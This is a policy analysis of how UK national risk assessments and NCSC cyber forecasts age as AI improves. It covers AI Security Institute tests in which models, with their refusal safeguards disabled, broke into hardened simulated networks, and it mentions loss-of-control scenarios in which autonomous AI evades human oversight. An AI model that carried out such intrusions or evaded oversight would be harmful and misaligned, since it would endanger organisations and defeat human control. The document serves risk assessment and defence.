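In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest network in every run they completed. The institute had hardened this network and had not deliberately planted a way in, and the models did original security research to get through. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

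The two results came about eight months apart, a third of the two-year window for attacks. The change was also abrupt. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on the hardest network, and the two later ones succeeded every time. Average ability may rise smoothly while the chance of completing a particular attack jumps from almost nothing to almost certain. A risk owner who assumed that the annual likelihood rises gradually would miss such a jump.

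The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse such requests. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. A company with a competent security team would be a harder target, and an ordinary OpenAI customer would have to get past the safeguards first.

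The network tests mainly measure an attacker's capability, and they are strong evidence that a computer can now supply the skill needed to break into a hardened network for the price of a hotel room. They don't measure intent. An assessor would also need to know who can obtain these models without safeguards and how often active defenders would catch attacks. The assessor could reasonably raise the estimated likelihood of serious cyber attacks on this evidence, but success in every test run doesn't mean that every real attack would succeed.

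### How far test results carry over to real work

Models tend to do worse when a task has no clear answer or depends on knowledge of a workplace. METR included some such tasks in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

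Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI, and argues that the gap between them is enormous and growing. According to the extrapolation, AI would complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability on 1 September 2026. He puts the real figure 133 times lower at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times lower at Google (about nine minutes).

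Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because the 26.7 hours was converted from scores on Epoch's index rather than measured directly by METR, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. If Naam is nevertheless right about the 133-fold gap, and real work improves at the same pace as test performance, real work would lag by about two years at the current doubling time. That delay could push a risk just outside a two-year assessment window, but the same risk would still fall within a five-year one. If real work also improves more slowly than test performance, as Naam believes the OpenAI data show, the delay would keep growing.

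Epoch AI tested AI systems on tasks its own employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the systems by the standard it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In October 2026, the two leading systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

Three weeks later, Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported on six models. None met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they roughly tie on Epoch's index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

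This trial is good evidence against assuming that a model with a high test score can replace a skilled employee. An official assessing the risk of sudden mass unemployment should give it a lot of weight. It is less reassuring about deliberate harm, because an attacker doesn't need to meet an employer's standard. Work at 82% of that standard might be good enough for a fraudulent email campaign even if it is useless for a research report. The best average score also rose by 17 points between the two rounds, so if the tasks and marking were comparable, even this demanding trial is reassuring only for a short time.

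### What AI adds to people's abilities

For many risks, the important question is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. The most direct way to measure this is to randomly assign people to different kinds of help and compare their results.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two models on a small scale. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot with a single task, and METR presents it as unpolished. But it shows that using a newer model can make a large practical difference, which matters if an assessor relies on a trial of an older one.

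The best-known trial in biology raises this problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), by a separate team also led by a researcher named Hong, followed 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

The finding matters because written tests can't show whether someone can handle cells and equipment. As of mid-2025, it was evidence against raising the estimated likelihood of a biological attack on the grounds that chatbots could make beginners competent in the laboratory. A trial of this size can still miss a moderate effect. If half the participants had AI help, and it raised the completion rate from 10% to 20%, the difference would more often than not fail to reach statistical significance. The trial also has little bearing on trained biologists, who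 already have the practical skills and might use AI for planning or troubleshooting.

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the task time horizon for software grew roughly 20-fold between mid-2025 and November 2026. Laboratory skills may not have improved nearly as fast, since a model can't do the physical work for its user. But an assessor scoring the risk in December 2026 has no comparable result for current models, so it is sensible to treat the trial as a starting point, widen the margin of error and ask for a repeat with newer models.

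## How an assessment ages between editions

A trial of mid-2025 AI models is a weak guide to the models of December 2026, and a national risk assessment loses value in the same way. Even if officials choose a sensible assessment window and score every risk correctly on the day they finish, planners keep using those scores for months or years. The age of the evidence they rely on depends on the production lag before publication and the revision cycle between editions.

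### Working out the age of the evidence

On publication day, the evidence is already as old as the production lag. It then gets a month older every month until a new edition replaces it, so

greatest age in use = production lag + revision cycle

average age in use = production lag + (revision cycle ÷ 2)

The second formula assumes that people consult the document equally often throughout its life.

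Suppose officials stop gathering evidence in January, publish in November and release the next edition 18 months later. Their evidence is 10 months old at publication, 28 months old just before the next edition, and 19 months old on average between the two. The table shows how much METR's task time horizon would grow over each of these periods, using the late-2026 doubling time of 3.6 months and the older estimate of 7 months.

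| Point in the edition's life | Age of evidence | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 10 months | 2.8 | 7-fold | 3-fold |
| Average | 19 months | 5.3 | 39-fold | 7-fold |
| Just before replacement | 28 months | 7.8 | 220-fold | 16-fold |

These multiples don't measure risk directly, but an official who judged in January what AI could do for an attacker would have had in mind very different systems from those in use when the edition is replaced. The growth factor at the edition's average age also understates the problem, because most of the growth comes late. At the faster pace, the factor averaged over the edition's life is about 61, compared with 39 at the average age.

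Shortening the lag keeps evidence fresher than shortening the cycle by the same amount. Cutting either by six months reduces the evidence's greatest age by six months, but cutting the lag also reduces its average age by six months, while cutting the cycle reduces the average by only three. Even an office that published every month would never give readers evidence less than ten months old if its lag were ten months.

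As an assessment ages, less of its window remains. In this example, if a two-year window starts when evidence gathering ends, ten months have passed by publication, and the window closes four months before the next edition. During those four months, the latest official likelihood refers to a period that is already over. A five-year window would still have 32 months left when the next edition comes out. The UK system uses the shorter window for attacks, so those estimates expire first.

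### The British editions since 2022

The British record is close to the worked example. The Cabinet Office based the 2023 register directly on the classified assessment that officials had finalised in autumn 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, at the end of that autumn. The government published the register in August 2023 and the next edition on 16 January 2025. Counting from mid-October 2022, the scores were about ten months old when the register was published and about 27 months old when the government replaced them. By then, any two-year window that started in autumn 2022 had ended about three months earlier.

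At METR's seven-month doubling time, which is the better guide to those years, task time horizons grew roughly 15-fold over the 27 months.

| Public edition | How the government treated AI | Age of the evidence at replacement |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | A mention in the foreword; a chronic risk with no acute entry | About 27 months |
| January 2025 | A chronic risk | At least 18 months |
| July 2026 | A chronic risk, and a stated reason for concern about cyber attacks | Still the current edition |

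The scores in the UK government's 2023 edition came from an assessment made too early to take ChatGPT into account. In the foreword, the government described AI as transforming the world and bringing both opportunities and risks. A minister can write a foreword in the week before publication, so it may be much newer than the scores. A reader who saw AI mentioned in the foreword could easily have assumed that the assessors had considered ChatGPT when they scored cyber attacks or disinformation.

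The second row of the table gives a minimum because the 2025 edition has no single evidence date. Officials used the latest information they had for each risk, and some of it may have been much older than the register. The government added to its assessment of AI in July 2025, when it published its first public analysis of chronic risks. The analysis covered 26 risks, including AI, under seven themes. But chronic risks have no likelihood scores, so planners could not use the analysis to find out how probable any AI emergency was.

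### What changed in July 2026

AI was much more prominent in the government's presentation of the 2026 edition. The Cabinet Office's press notice for the launch, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), reported seven new risks and linked the new cyber entries to the growing sophistication and spread of AI. Officials removed one risk, disruption to Russian gas supplies, because the country now depends less on Russian gas.

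The UK government names these additions in its guide to the edition:

- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- disruption to data infrastructure
- a "digital resilience failure", such as a mass IT outage
- interference in democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

The press notice also includes a cyber attack on police systems, which brings the additions to eight. One of the eight is probably a reworked version of an older entry, because the totals fit seven additions better. CLTR counted 89 risks in the 2023 edition, and the 2026 edition has 95. If the 2025 edition kept the total at 89, seven additions and one removal would give 95.

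AI appears only as something that makes other risks worse, chiefly cyber attacks, and none of the eight risks is about AI itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that all three new cyber attacks have a likelihood of 5 to 25% and a moderate impact, which means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. In the water scenario, attackers use destructive software to stop a company from seeing or controlling its systems, and recovery takes several months.

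A likelihood of 5 to 25% doesn't show how much AI contributed to it, or which generation of models the assessors had in mind. A water company that learned of a much stronger model in the autumn therefore couldn't adjust the July score itself.

The new entry on digital failure also shows roughly how long a new scenario takes to reach the public. It draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers in many countries. The January 2025 register had no such entry, and the new one appeared in July 2026, two years after the outage.

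Officials can add examples to existing entries far more quickly, because an example doesn't need the owner, scenario, scores and expert challenge that a new entry does. The 2026 guide mentions the hantavirus outbreak of May 2026, which occurred only about two months earlier. If a new kind of AI incident took as long as the IT outage to become a public entry, the technology would have gone through almost seven doublings by the time the entry appeared. The classified assessment may have covered digital failure much sooner, so ministers may not have waited the two years that public readers did.

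### How the "dynamic" process works

The "dynamic" NSRA process that the UK government announced in January 2025 is a form of rolling review, in which officials can reassess risks one at a time. The government reports on this work under the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's third recommendation, which called for a better approach to risk assessment.

In March 2022, more than two years before it answered the Inquiry, the government had already told the House of Lords committee that it would update risks continuously. Most of its promises under the third recommendation concern the content of the assessments: more scenarios for each risk, closer attention to vulnerable people and stronger challenge from outside experts. The government also promised to monitor how it carried out these commitments, and much of what is publicly known about how the process works comes from the resulting progress report.

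Officials update the assessment in rounds. They held one in early 2025 and began another that June. During a round, the department responsible for a risk revises its entry, and groups of outside experts review it. The government had set up five of these groups by mid-2025 and planned three more by early 2026. If a revision substantially raises a risk's assessed impact, officials mark that risk as a priority for the national programme of emergency exercises.

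The Cabinet Office is also building a digital version of the assessment, called the Risk and Insight Navigator, in which risk owners would enter revisions directly. This could shorten the production lag considerably, since others could see a change without waiting for a complete document. In mid-2025, only Cabinet Office teams could use it, and the government was testing wider access.

The COBR Directorate, the part of the Cabinet Office that handles crises, watches for changes between rounds and picks out risks that need more preparation. It is less clear who must reconsider a risk's score. Neither the 2025 progress report nor the 2026 guide gives a rule for how much new evidence obliges a department to reassess a risk.

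The gap matters more for AI than for most subjects, because the people who discover a change are often not the people who own the risk. Suppose the AI Security Institute finds that a new model can break into industrial control systems. The department that owns the water risk has to learn of the result, understand what it means for water companies and decide that it changes the score. The owner of a flooding risk has an easier job, because it already works with floods and rainfall records every day. The choice between fixed review dates and events that start a review automatically therefore affects how quickly a test result can change a score.

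The public register follows on a separate schedule. According to the government's 2026 guide, officials update it "at appropriate intervals", which doesn't commit them to a date. In 2023, CLTR asked how the public version would keep up. The best available answer is that the last two editions came out eighteen months apart, down from about three years between the editions of 2017, 2020 and 2023.

The evidence reaches very different ages under the two schedules. If officials revised a risk every six months and took two months to finish each revision, people with access to the classified version would never use evidence more than eight months old. Public readers would have to add the time between the risk's last revision and publication to the time since publication. If one entry in a register was revised a month before publication and another a year before, the evidence behind them would be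 at least 19 and 30 months old eighteen months after publication, although both carry the same cover date.

Local resilience forums, the groups through which emergency services, councils and health bodies plan together, can use the classified assessment. The delay therefore mainly affects businesses and charities, which rely on the public version. Some of those businesses run data centres and water systems, the targets in the new entries. Printing the date of the last assessment beside each score would help them, take very little effort and be unlikely to help an attacker.

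### AI agents and loss of control

Two government publications since July 2026 provide an early test of how well the current register is ageing. On 12 October, 90 days after the register appeared, ministers announced work on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. The announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), assigns this work to the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence.

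Ministers also said they would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, where an AI system almost causes serious harm. They said they would explore using a cyber security bill already in preparation to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks. The risks they named included loss of control, in which an autonomous AI system evades human oversight.

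The October plans were at an early stage, and ministers still had to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to carry out any new duties. But the government was now preparing for a kind of emergency that the public register's new entries, published three months earlier, did not cover.

The parliamentary record suggests that the register had not simply gone out of date. In an exchange on 25 February 2026, republished on Parallel Parliament's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not commit to including them. He replied that all risks were under review, that the 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's separate AI risk register already included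 loss of control.

So the government knew about the risk at least four and a half months before it published the 2026 edition. Faster updates alone would not have produced an entry, because officials had put the subject in a different register. They may have had good reasons, since a loss-of-control scenario has little precedent and would be hard to score over either two or five years. As a result, a hospital or utility consulting the public register found no loss-of-control scenario to rehearse. Jarvis's answer also does not make clear whether the classified NSRA contained one.

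AI progress after July may still have made the October work more urgent. At the late-2026 doubling time, task time horizons would have grown about 1.8-fold in those 90 days, and ministers described frontier systems as increasingly able to act on their own. Even so, the case is much better evidence of a problem with categories than with the revision cycle.

### The cyber centre's warning

The second publication is a clearer case of ageing. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC responded to the AI Security Institute's latest tests, in which two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by Peter Haigh, states in its summary that frontier AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

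The NCSC also considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to accounts of the post by a technology news site (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026) and a British IT security firm (fromIT, *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*). The NCSC was advising organisations about their own analyses, not commenting on the NSRA, but the reasoning applies to any cyber assessment because every such assessment has to estimate attackers' skill.

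On 1 December, the newest analysis from 2025 was eleven months old. If an assessment goes out of date after eleven months, the 2023 cyber scores were almost out of date when the government published them, because that year's register took nearly that long to produce. However, AI was probably improving more slowly then.

Whether the July 2026 register meets the NCSC's standard depends on when the owners of its cyber risks last gathered evidence. A lag of more than six and a half months before publication would put that evidence in 2025. If the lag was ten months, as in 2022 and 2023, the evidence dates from about September 2025 and is out of date by the NCSC's standard. If it was three months, the evidence dates from April 2026, the month in which a model first beat the institute's small test network. The dynamic process makes the shorter lag quite possible, but readers cannot tell from the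 public register how long the lag was.

Even evidence from the week of publication would have missed the results that prompted the warning. KBY Technologies reports that AI companies released the three tested models between July and November 2026. The institute's own work had a similar delay, since it spent five months building the network and models defeated it in the first round of tests. The institute may soon need a harder network.

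All this is a good reason to reassess the cyber entries, but it does not prove their scores are wrong. The NCSC warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those below its recommended standards. It also expected that defenders could probably detect such attacks, though detection helps only if they respond in time.

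The scoring bands are also wide, so whether a score changes depends on where in its band an attack's likelihood started. An attack with a 6% chance over two years could become four times as likely and still score 4, while one with a 20% chance would need to become only a little over a quarter more likely to reach 5. The public register shows only the band, so its readers can't tell whether the new evidence would raise the score of any of the three new cyber attacks, though the officials who wrote the entries could probably work it out quickly.

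### Whether the system keeps pace

In its 2026 progress report on resilience, the Cabinet Office describes its approach to risk assessment as "robust and agile". It points to constant monitoring by the COBR Directorate, expert panels with independent chairs, and regular updates of its different risk documents. The report's short paragraph on AI mentions risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, and the spread of fake news through convincing AI-made images and video. It also mentions a plan to stay "ahead of the curve".

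The 2026 edition supports part of this claim, because officials reconsidered old entries as well as adding new ones. They raised the impact of a major water supply failure to the highest score after finding that it would affect essential services much more than they had thought. They also included lessons from the power cuts that spread across Spain and Portugal in 2025. These changes are evidence that reassessment can alter a score, though neither concerned a technology that changes within months.

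The register arguably doesn't have to keep pace on its own. The government calls it a planning tool, not a prediction. It helps planners prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of water or power. A hospital needs bottled water and tankers whether a burst main, a human hacker or an AI agent cut off its supply, so an outdated likelihood estimate does little harm to that kind of plan. Faster channels can carry urgent news. The NCSC published its post on the same day that the institute's test results came out, and told organisations to fix weaknesses in internet-facing systems within hours.

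This works well for cyber security, where a specialist body can issue warnings overnight, but it would work less well for a risk whose owner has no such channel. Planning for common consequences also assumes that emergencies unfold at a familiar speed and scale, but in the government's October announcement, the Cabinet Office said that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Stocks of bottled water would still help, but a plan to send tankers from one region to another would not if both had lost their supply.

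Outsiders can't tell how well the classified process performs. The public register listed 89 risks in 2023, by CLTR's count, up from 38 in 2020, because the government published many that it had previously kept secret. But readers still can't see when officials last revised a particular risk, whether they changed a score after the network tests of April or December, or how much weight they gave to AI when they did.

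There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a detailed account of which attacks worry officials most would help attackers. But an independent check would not require publishing it. The National Audit Office has already traced one risk, severe space weather, from its scenario to the government's preparations. If auditors did the same for a cyber attack on water infrastructure, they could compare the dates when officials revised the scenario with the dates of the main AI test results, and report only the number of months between them.

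## How official AI forecasts with fixed end dates have fared

Outsiders can't see how officials revise the classified assessment, but they can check some of the government's public forecasts about AI. Since 2023, the UK government and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have published four forecasts that look roughly two years ahead. Two have passed their end dates and a third is close to its own, so they provide a small test of how well officials can forecast AI over the shorter of the two assessment windows.

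### The 2023 paper on risks to 2025

UK government officials wrote *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* when ChatGPT was less than a year old. They looked no further than 2025 because, they explained, AI was progressing rapidly, nobody agreed on how to compare models, and the models could do too many different things for anyone to assess the risks easily. The government gives much the same reason for assessing attacks over only two years.

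Officials' main judgement was that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. They expected it to make some threats much faster and larger. Fraud, cyber attacks and other digital risks would be the most likely and most harmful, but political and social risks would grow to be as significant. Officials thought it unlikely that progress would slow, or that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. They also expected that terrorists would still need physical supplies, which would limit AI's usefulness for sophisticated physical attacks.

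The paper excluded military uses of AI, and its list of the most significant risks did not include loss of control. Officials thought AI might speed up work in fields such as biotechnology and quantum computing, but that any resulting increase in risk would probably come after 2025. The paper did not estimate how large that increase might be.

The UK government's end date was vague. It was "the next 18 months" in one place and "by 2025" in others. Eighteen months from autumn 2023 is spring 2025, and "by 2025" could mean either the start or the end of that year.

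### What "unlikely" means

The UK government's 2023 paper and the NCSC's forecasts both use British intelligence analysts' standard terms for likelihood. The 2023 paper includes the percentages that the terms represent.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
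| Almost certain | 95–100% |

"Unlikely" here means roughly three chances in ten, although in ordinary speech it can sound like a dismissal. If analysts call ten events unlikely, about three of them should happen. If none of the events an analyst called unlikely ever happened, the analyst would be using the word incorrectly.

The scale does not include words such as "could" and "potential". In 2023, officials wrote that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026. No outcome would contradict that sentence, so it can't be used to judge their accuracy.

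### Three cyber forecasts in three years

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, covered the next two years. Its main judgement was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks. The NCSC expected AI to do this by improving existing methods and thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

It also estimated how much AI would help three kinds of attacker at each stage of an attack. Novices would gain most from AI in phishing, where attackers trick people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files. They would gain nothing in "lateral movement", which means getting from the first hacked computer to others on its network. Highly skilled state hackers would gain only minimally at that stage.

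All these judgements assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during the two years, and the NCSC advised keeping that assumption under review. If a breakthrough had happened, the forecast would no longer have applied, so it could not have been counted as wrong.

The NCSC published the second edition, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, the minister who launched it, said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment, so some of the evidence may have been much older than the report. The NCSC now expected the most significant development to be the use of AI to find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. It still thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027, and expected skilled people to remain involved.

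The third, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in November 2026 and covers the period to 2028. The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, also makes forecasts to 2028. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the review considers it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack will use AI-powered malware against critical infrastructure by that date. Ransomware locks an organisation's data until it pays. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) quotes another forecast from the review, that China, Russia and other states will highly likely use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028.

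"Highly likely" in the NCSC's forecast means 80 to 90%. In July, the government gave each of the three new cyber attack scenarios in the National Risk Register a likelihood of 5 to 25%. Both can be right, because each entry in the register describes one serious scenario, such as an attack that takes a water company months to recover from, while the NCSC's forecast would cover even a minor ransomware attack on any hospital, bank or power company. A planner who read both without checking the definitions might conclude that the risk had risen at least threefold since July.

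### More flaws found, but how much more harm?

The clearest change in the 2026 records is the rise in known software flaws. By mid-November, the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, similarly said in a speech that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

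VulnCheck found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited grew with the total. If the share was 1.4% in both years, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded by mid-November 2026 and fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. The 2026 figure may still rise, because attackers sometimes take months to exploit a flaw.

According to Martin, however, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discoveries. This seems to conflict with a doubling in the number of exploited flaws. One possible explanation is that VulnCheck counts flaws, while the experts were thinking of attacks. Criminals may use one flaw against thousands of companies and another against a single target, so the number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of the number of victims.

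Records of incidents don't show a clear rise in harm either. The government's 2025/26 survey found that 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack, about the same as in the previous survey, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. More businesses than before reported losing revenue or share value as a result, though only 5% did.

The NCSC's figures vary considerably from year to year. In its 2025 review, "highly significant" incidents rose by 50% (Jarnecki, *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, 2025). Nearly half of the incidents it handled that year were nationally significant, a record (Chatham House, *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed*, 2025). In the year to August 2026, the NCSC supported 337 incidents and rated 80 of them, or 24%, as nationally significant (Constantin). The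 share of nationally significant incidents thus fell by about half from the previous year, as AI began to find flaws much faster. Part of the fall could reflect a change in which incidents the NCSC supports.

The definitions behind these figures are unclear. According to Computer Weekly, Horne also said that the NCSC had managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it between January and May 2026. Either infrastructure-related incidents in those five months alone made up well over half of the year's 337 supported incidents, or the two counts use different rules.

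Defenders can use the same tools as attackers, which may explain why harm has not risen as fast as the discovery of security flaws. The government has tested frontier AI on its own networks and found hundreds of potential security problems. According to a commentary published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, people worried in the 2000s about tools that automated hacking, but security teams adopted those tools too and they became standard. The commentary argues that disruption is often greatest before defenders adapt. If so, low harm in 2026 could mean either that defenders are keeping up or that attackers have barely started.

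### Grading the judgements

The next table grades selected judgements from each publication. "Borne out" means events matched the judgement. "Too slow" means AI advanced faster than officials expected, and "too fast" would mean a predicted change did not happen in time. "Untestable" means no public record can show whether the judgement was right. Grades for the May 2025 edition are provisional, and the forecasts to 2028 are still open.

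| Published | Judgement, with the official wording for its probability | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI progress slows by 2025: unlikely | METR's doubling time for AI ability stayed the same or shortened | Borne out |
| 2023 | AI fully automates hacking by 2025: unlikely | No model beat the AI Security Institute's small test network until April 2026 | Borne out |
| 2023 | AI amplifies existing risks more than it creates new ones: "more likely" | Familiar methods still caused most successful cyber attacks in 2026 | Borne out for cyber |
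| 2023 | Political risks become as significant as digital ones: no set term | No common measure exists | Untestable |
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume of attacks: almost certain | Share of businesses affected was steady; AI's part unknown | Untestable |
| January 2024 | AI heightens the impact of attacks: almost certain | "Highly significant" incidents rose 50% in the 2025 review; AI's part unknown | Untestable |
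| January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI before 2025: unlikely | In May 2025, the NCSC still described AI mainly as an aid to existing methods | Borne out |
| January 2024 | Only already capable attackers gain help in finding flaws and writing malware: highly likely | The surge in discovered flaws came in 2026, around or after the end of the window | Borne out, narrowly |
| May 2025 | Finding and exploiting flaws is AI's most significant cyber use: highly likely | Recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026, mostly because of AI | Borne out |
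| May 2025 | AI improves existing methods and does not create new kinds of attack: highly likely | Four familiar methods started 88% of incidents at large organisations | Borne out so far |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027: unlikely | Models broke into a hardened test network without human help | Too slow |
| May 2025 | AI increases attacks on systems without the latest fixes: almost certain | Exploited flaws may have doubled, but experts saw no matching rise in exploitation | Untestable so far |
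| November 2026 | Ransomware attack on critical infrastructure with AI-powered malware by 2028: highly likely | Needs a definition of "AI-powered" | Open |
| November 2026 | Hostile states routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028: highly likely | Needs a threshold for "routinely" | Open |
| November 2026 | AI increases the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations: highly likely | Needs a baseline from 2026 | Open |

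The verdict on the full automation forecast is the most open to dispute. The NCSC was forecasting what attackers would develop, but the evidence comes from a simulation whose conditions favoured the models. A strict assessor could wait for an attack on a real company before calling the forecast wrong. But the NCSC expected skilled people to "remain in the loop", and in the December 2026 tests the models worked without them. The forecast therefore underestimated how quickly the technology's capabilities would advance.

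The NCSC called the development unlikely, meaning it had a 25 to 35% chance, so the fact that it happened doesn't make the forecast a bad one. A forecast of 70% would look better now, but only modestly, because it would have given the outcome a little over twice the probability that the NCSC did.

The January 2024 headline forecast is more troubling, because the NCSC was almost certain of it and nobody can properly check it. Many attacks leave no sign of whether the attacker used AI, and the number of recorded attacks also depends on wars, ransom payments and how many victims report them. In its annual review, the NCSC (2024) stated that criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but it was confirming its own forecast and gave no figure for AI's contribution. ISMS.online's blog post *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them* also holds that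 many of the NCSC's predictions came true, but the company is hardly neutral because it sells security-compliance software.

The ransomware forecast will be hard to judge in 2028 for the same reason. Some people will call ordinary malware AI-powered if a criminal asked a chatbot to help write it. By that definition, the event may already have happened without anyone noticing. If the definition requires malware to consult an AI model while it runs, investigators could often tell from the code. The NCSC could settle the question now by publishing a definition.

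### Replaced before the window closed

The NCSC replaced its January 2024 forecast after about 15 months, with roughly eight months left to run. It replaced its May 2025 forecast after about 18 months. It had presented that forecast as covering "the next two years", which would leave about six months.

Replacing a forecast before its end date is not a sign that it failed. A weather service issues a new five-day forecast every day without implying that the previous day's was wrong.

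The series is harder to defend if events overtake an edition before the next one is published. The first strong public evidence on full automation came from the network test of April 2026, about seven months before the next full edition. Officials gave warnings in the meantime. Martin reports that in June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the UK, warned that AI would transform cyber security in months, "not years". In a mid-2026 lecture covered in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne gave the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

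The NCSC was updating its public position, but partly outside the assessment series. By the summer, officials had indicated in speeches and alerts that they expected faster change, while the latest full assessment still rated fully automated attacks as unlikely in the period to 2027. The third edition may become outdated just as quickly, since within about a month of publishing it the NCSC was describing a "major step change" in what AI could do for attackers.

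Readers also can't easily see what officials learned from one edition to the next. The NCSC said its May 2025 assessment built on the 2024 one, but it did not mark the earlier judgements right or wrong. It also framed its questions differently in 2025, with no counterpart to the 2024 estimates for each type of attacker, so readers can't compare the two editions stage by stage. Repeating a few questions word for word and listing the old answers beside the new ones would make it much easier to tell an update from a correction.

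### Scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, describes five possible scenarios for AI in 2030 without forecasting which one will happen. In one, highly capable and autonomous systems take people by surprise. In another, AI disappoints investors and users. The other three concern disruption to jobs, widespread misuse, and powerful systems whose safety remains in doubt.

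Using scenarios avoids the main weakness of the 2023 paper, which stopped at 2025 because later years were too uncertain. Officials can discuss those years without claiming to know what will happen. For example, a department can check whether a plan for retraining workers would make sense both if AI replaced many jobs and if it fell short of expectations. If the plan works in only one of these futures, the department knows which outcome the plan depends on.

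But nobody can grade the scenarios like the forecasts in the table above, because they have no probabilities and whatever happens by 2030 will resemble one of them or a mixture. A minister also can't use them to work out how much to spend on preparing for each.

Officials could combine the two methods by giving each scenario a rough probability and revising it as evidence arrives. Suppose they had started with 20% for each of the five scenarios, treating them as the only possibilities, and then judged the progress seen by late 2026 to be a tenth as likely under the disappointing scenario as under any of the others. The probability of the disappointing scenario would fall to about 2%, and each of the others would rise to about 24%. The starting figures are arbitrary, but the revision would show planners which scenarios officials now thought unlikely and leave a record that others could check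 later.

### What such a small sample can show

Of the twelve judgements in the first three publications, eight are testable, and seven of those proved correct. None of the eight predicted faster change than occurred. If the eight were independent, this record would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to over 99%. The real uncertainty is greater because several of them depend on the same fact, that hackers still use familiar methods. A different selection of judgements could also easily change the score.

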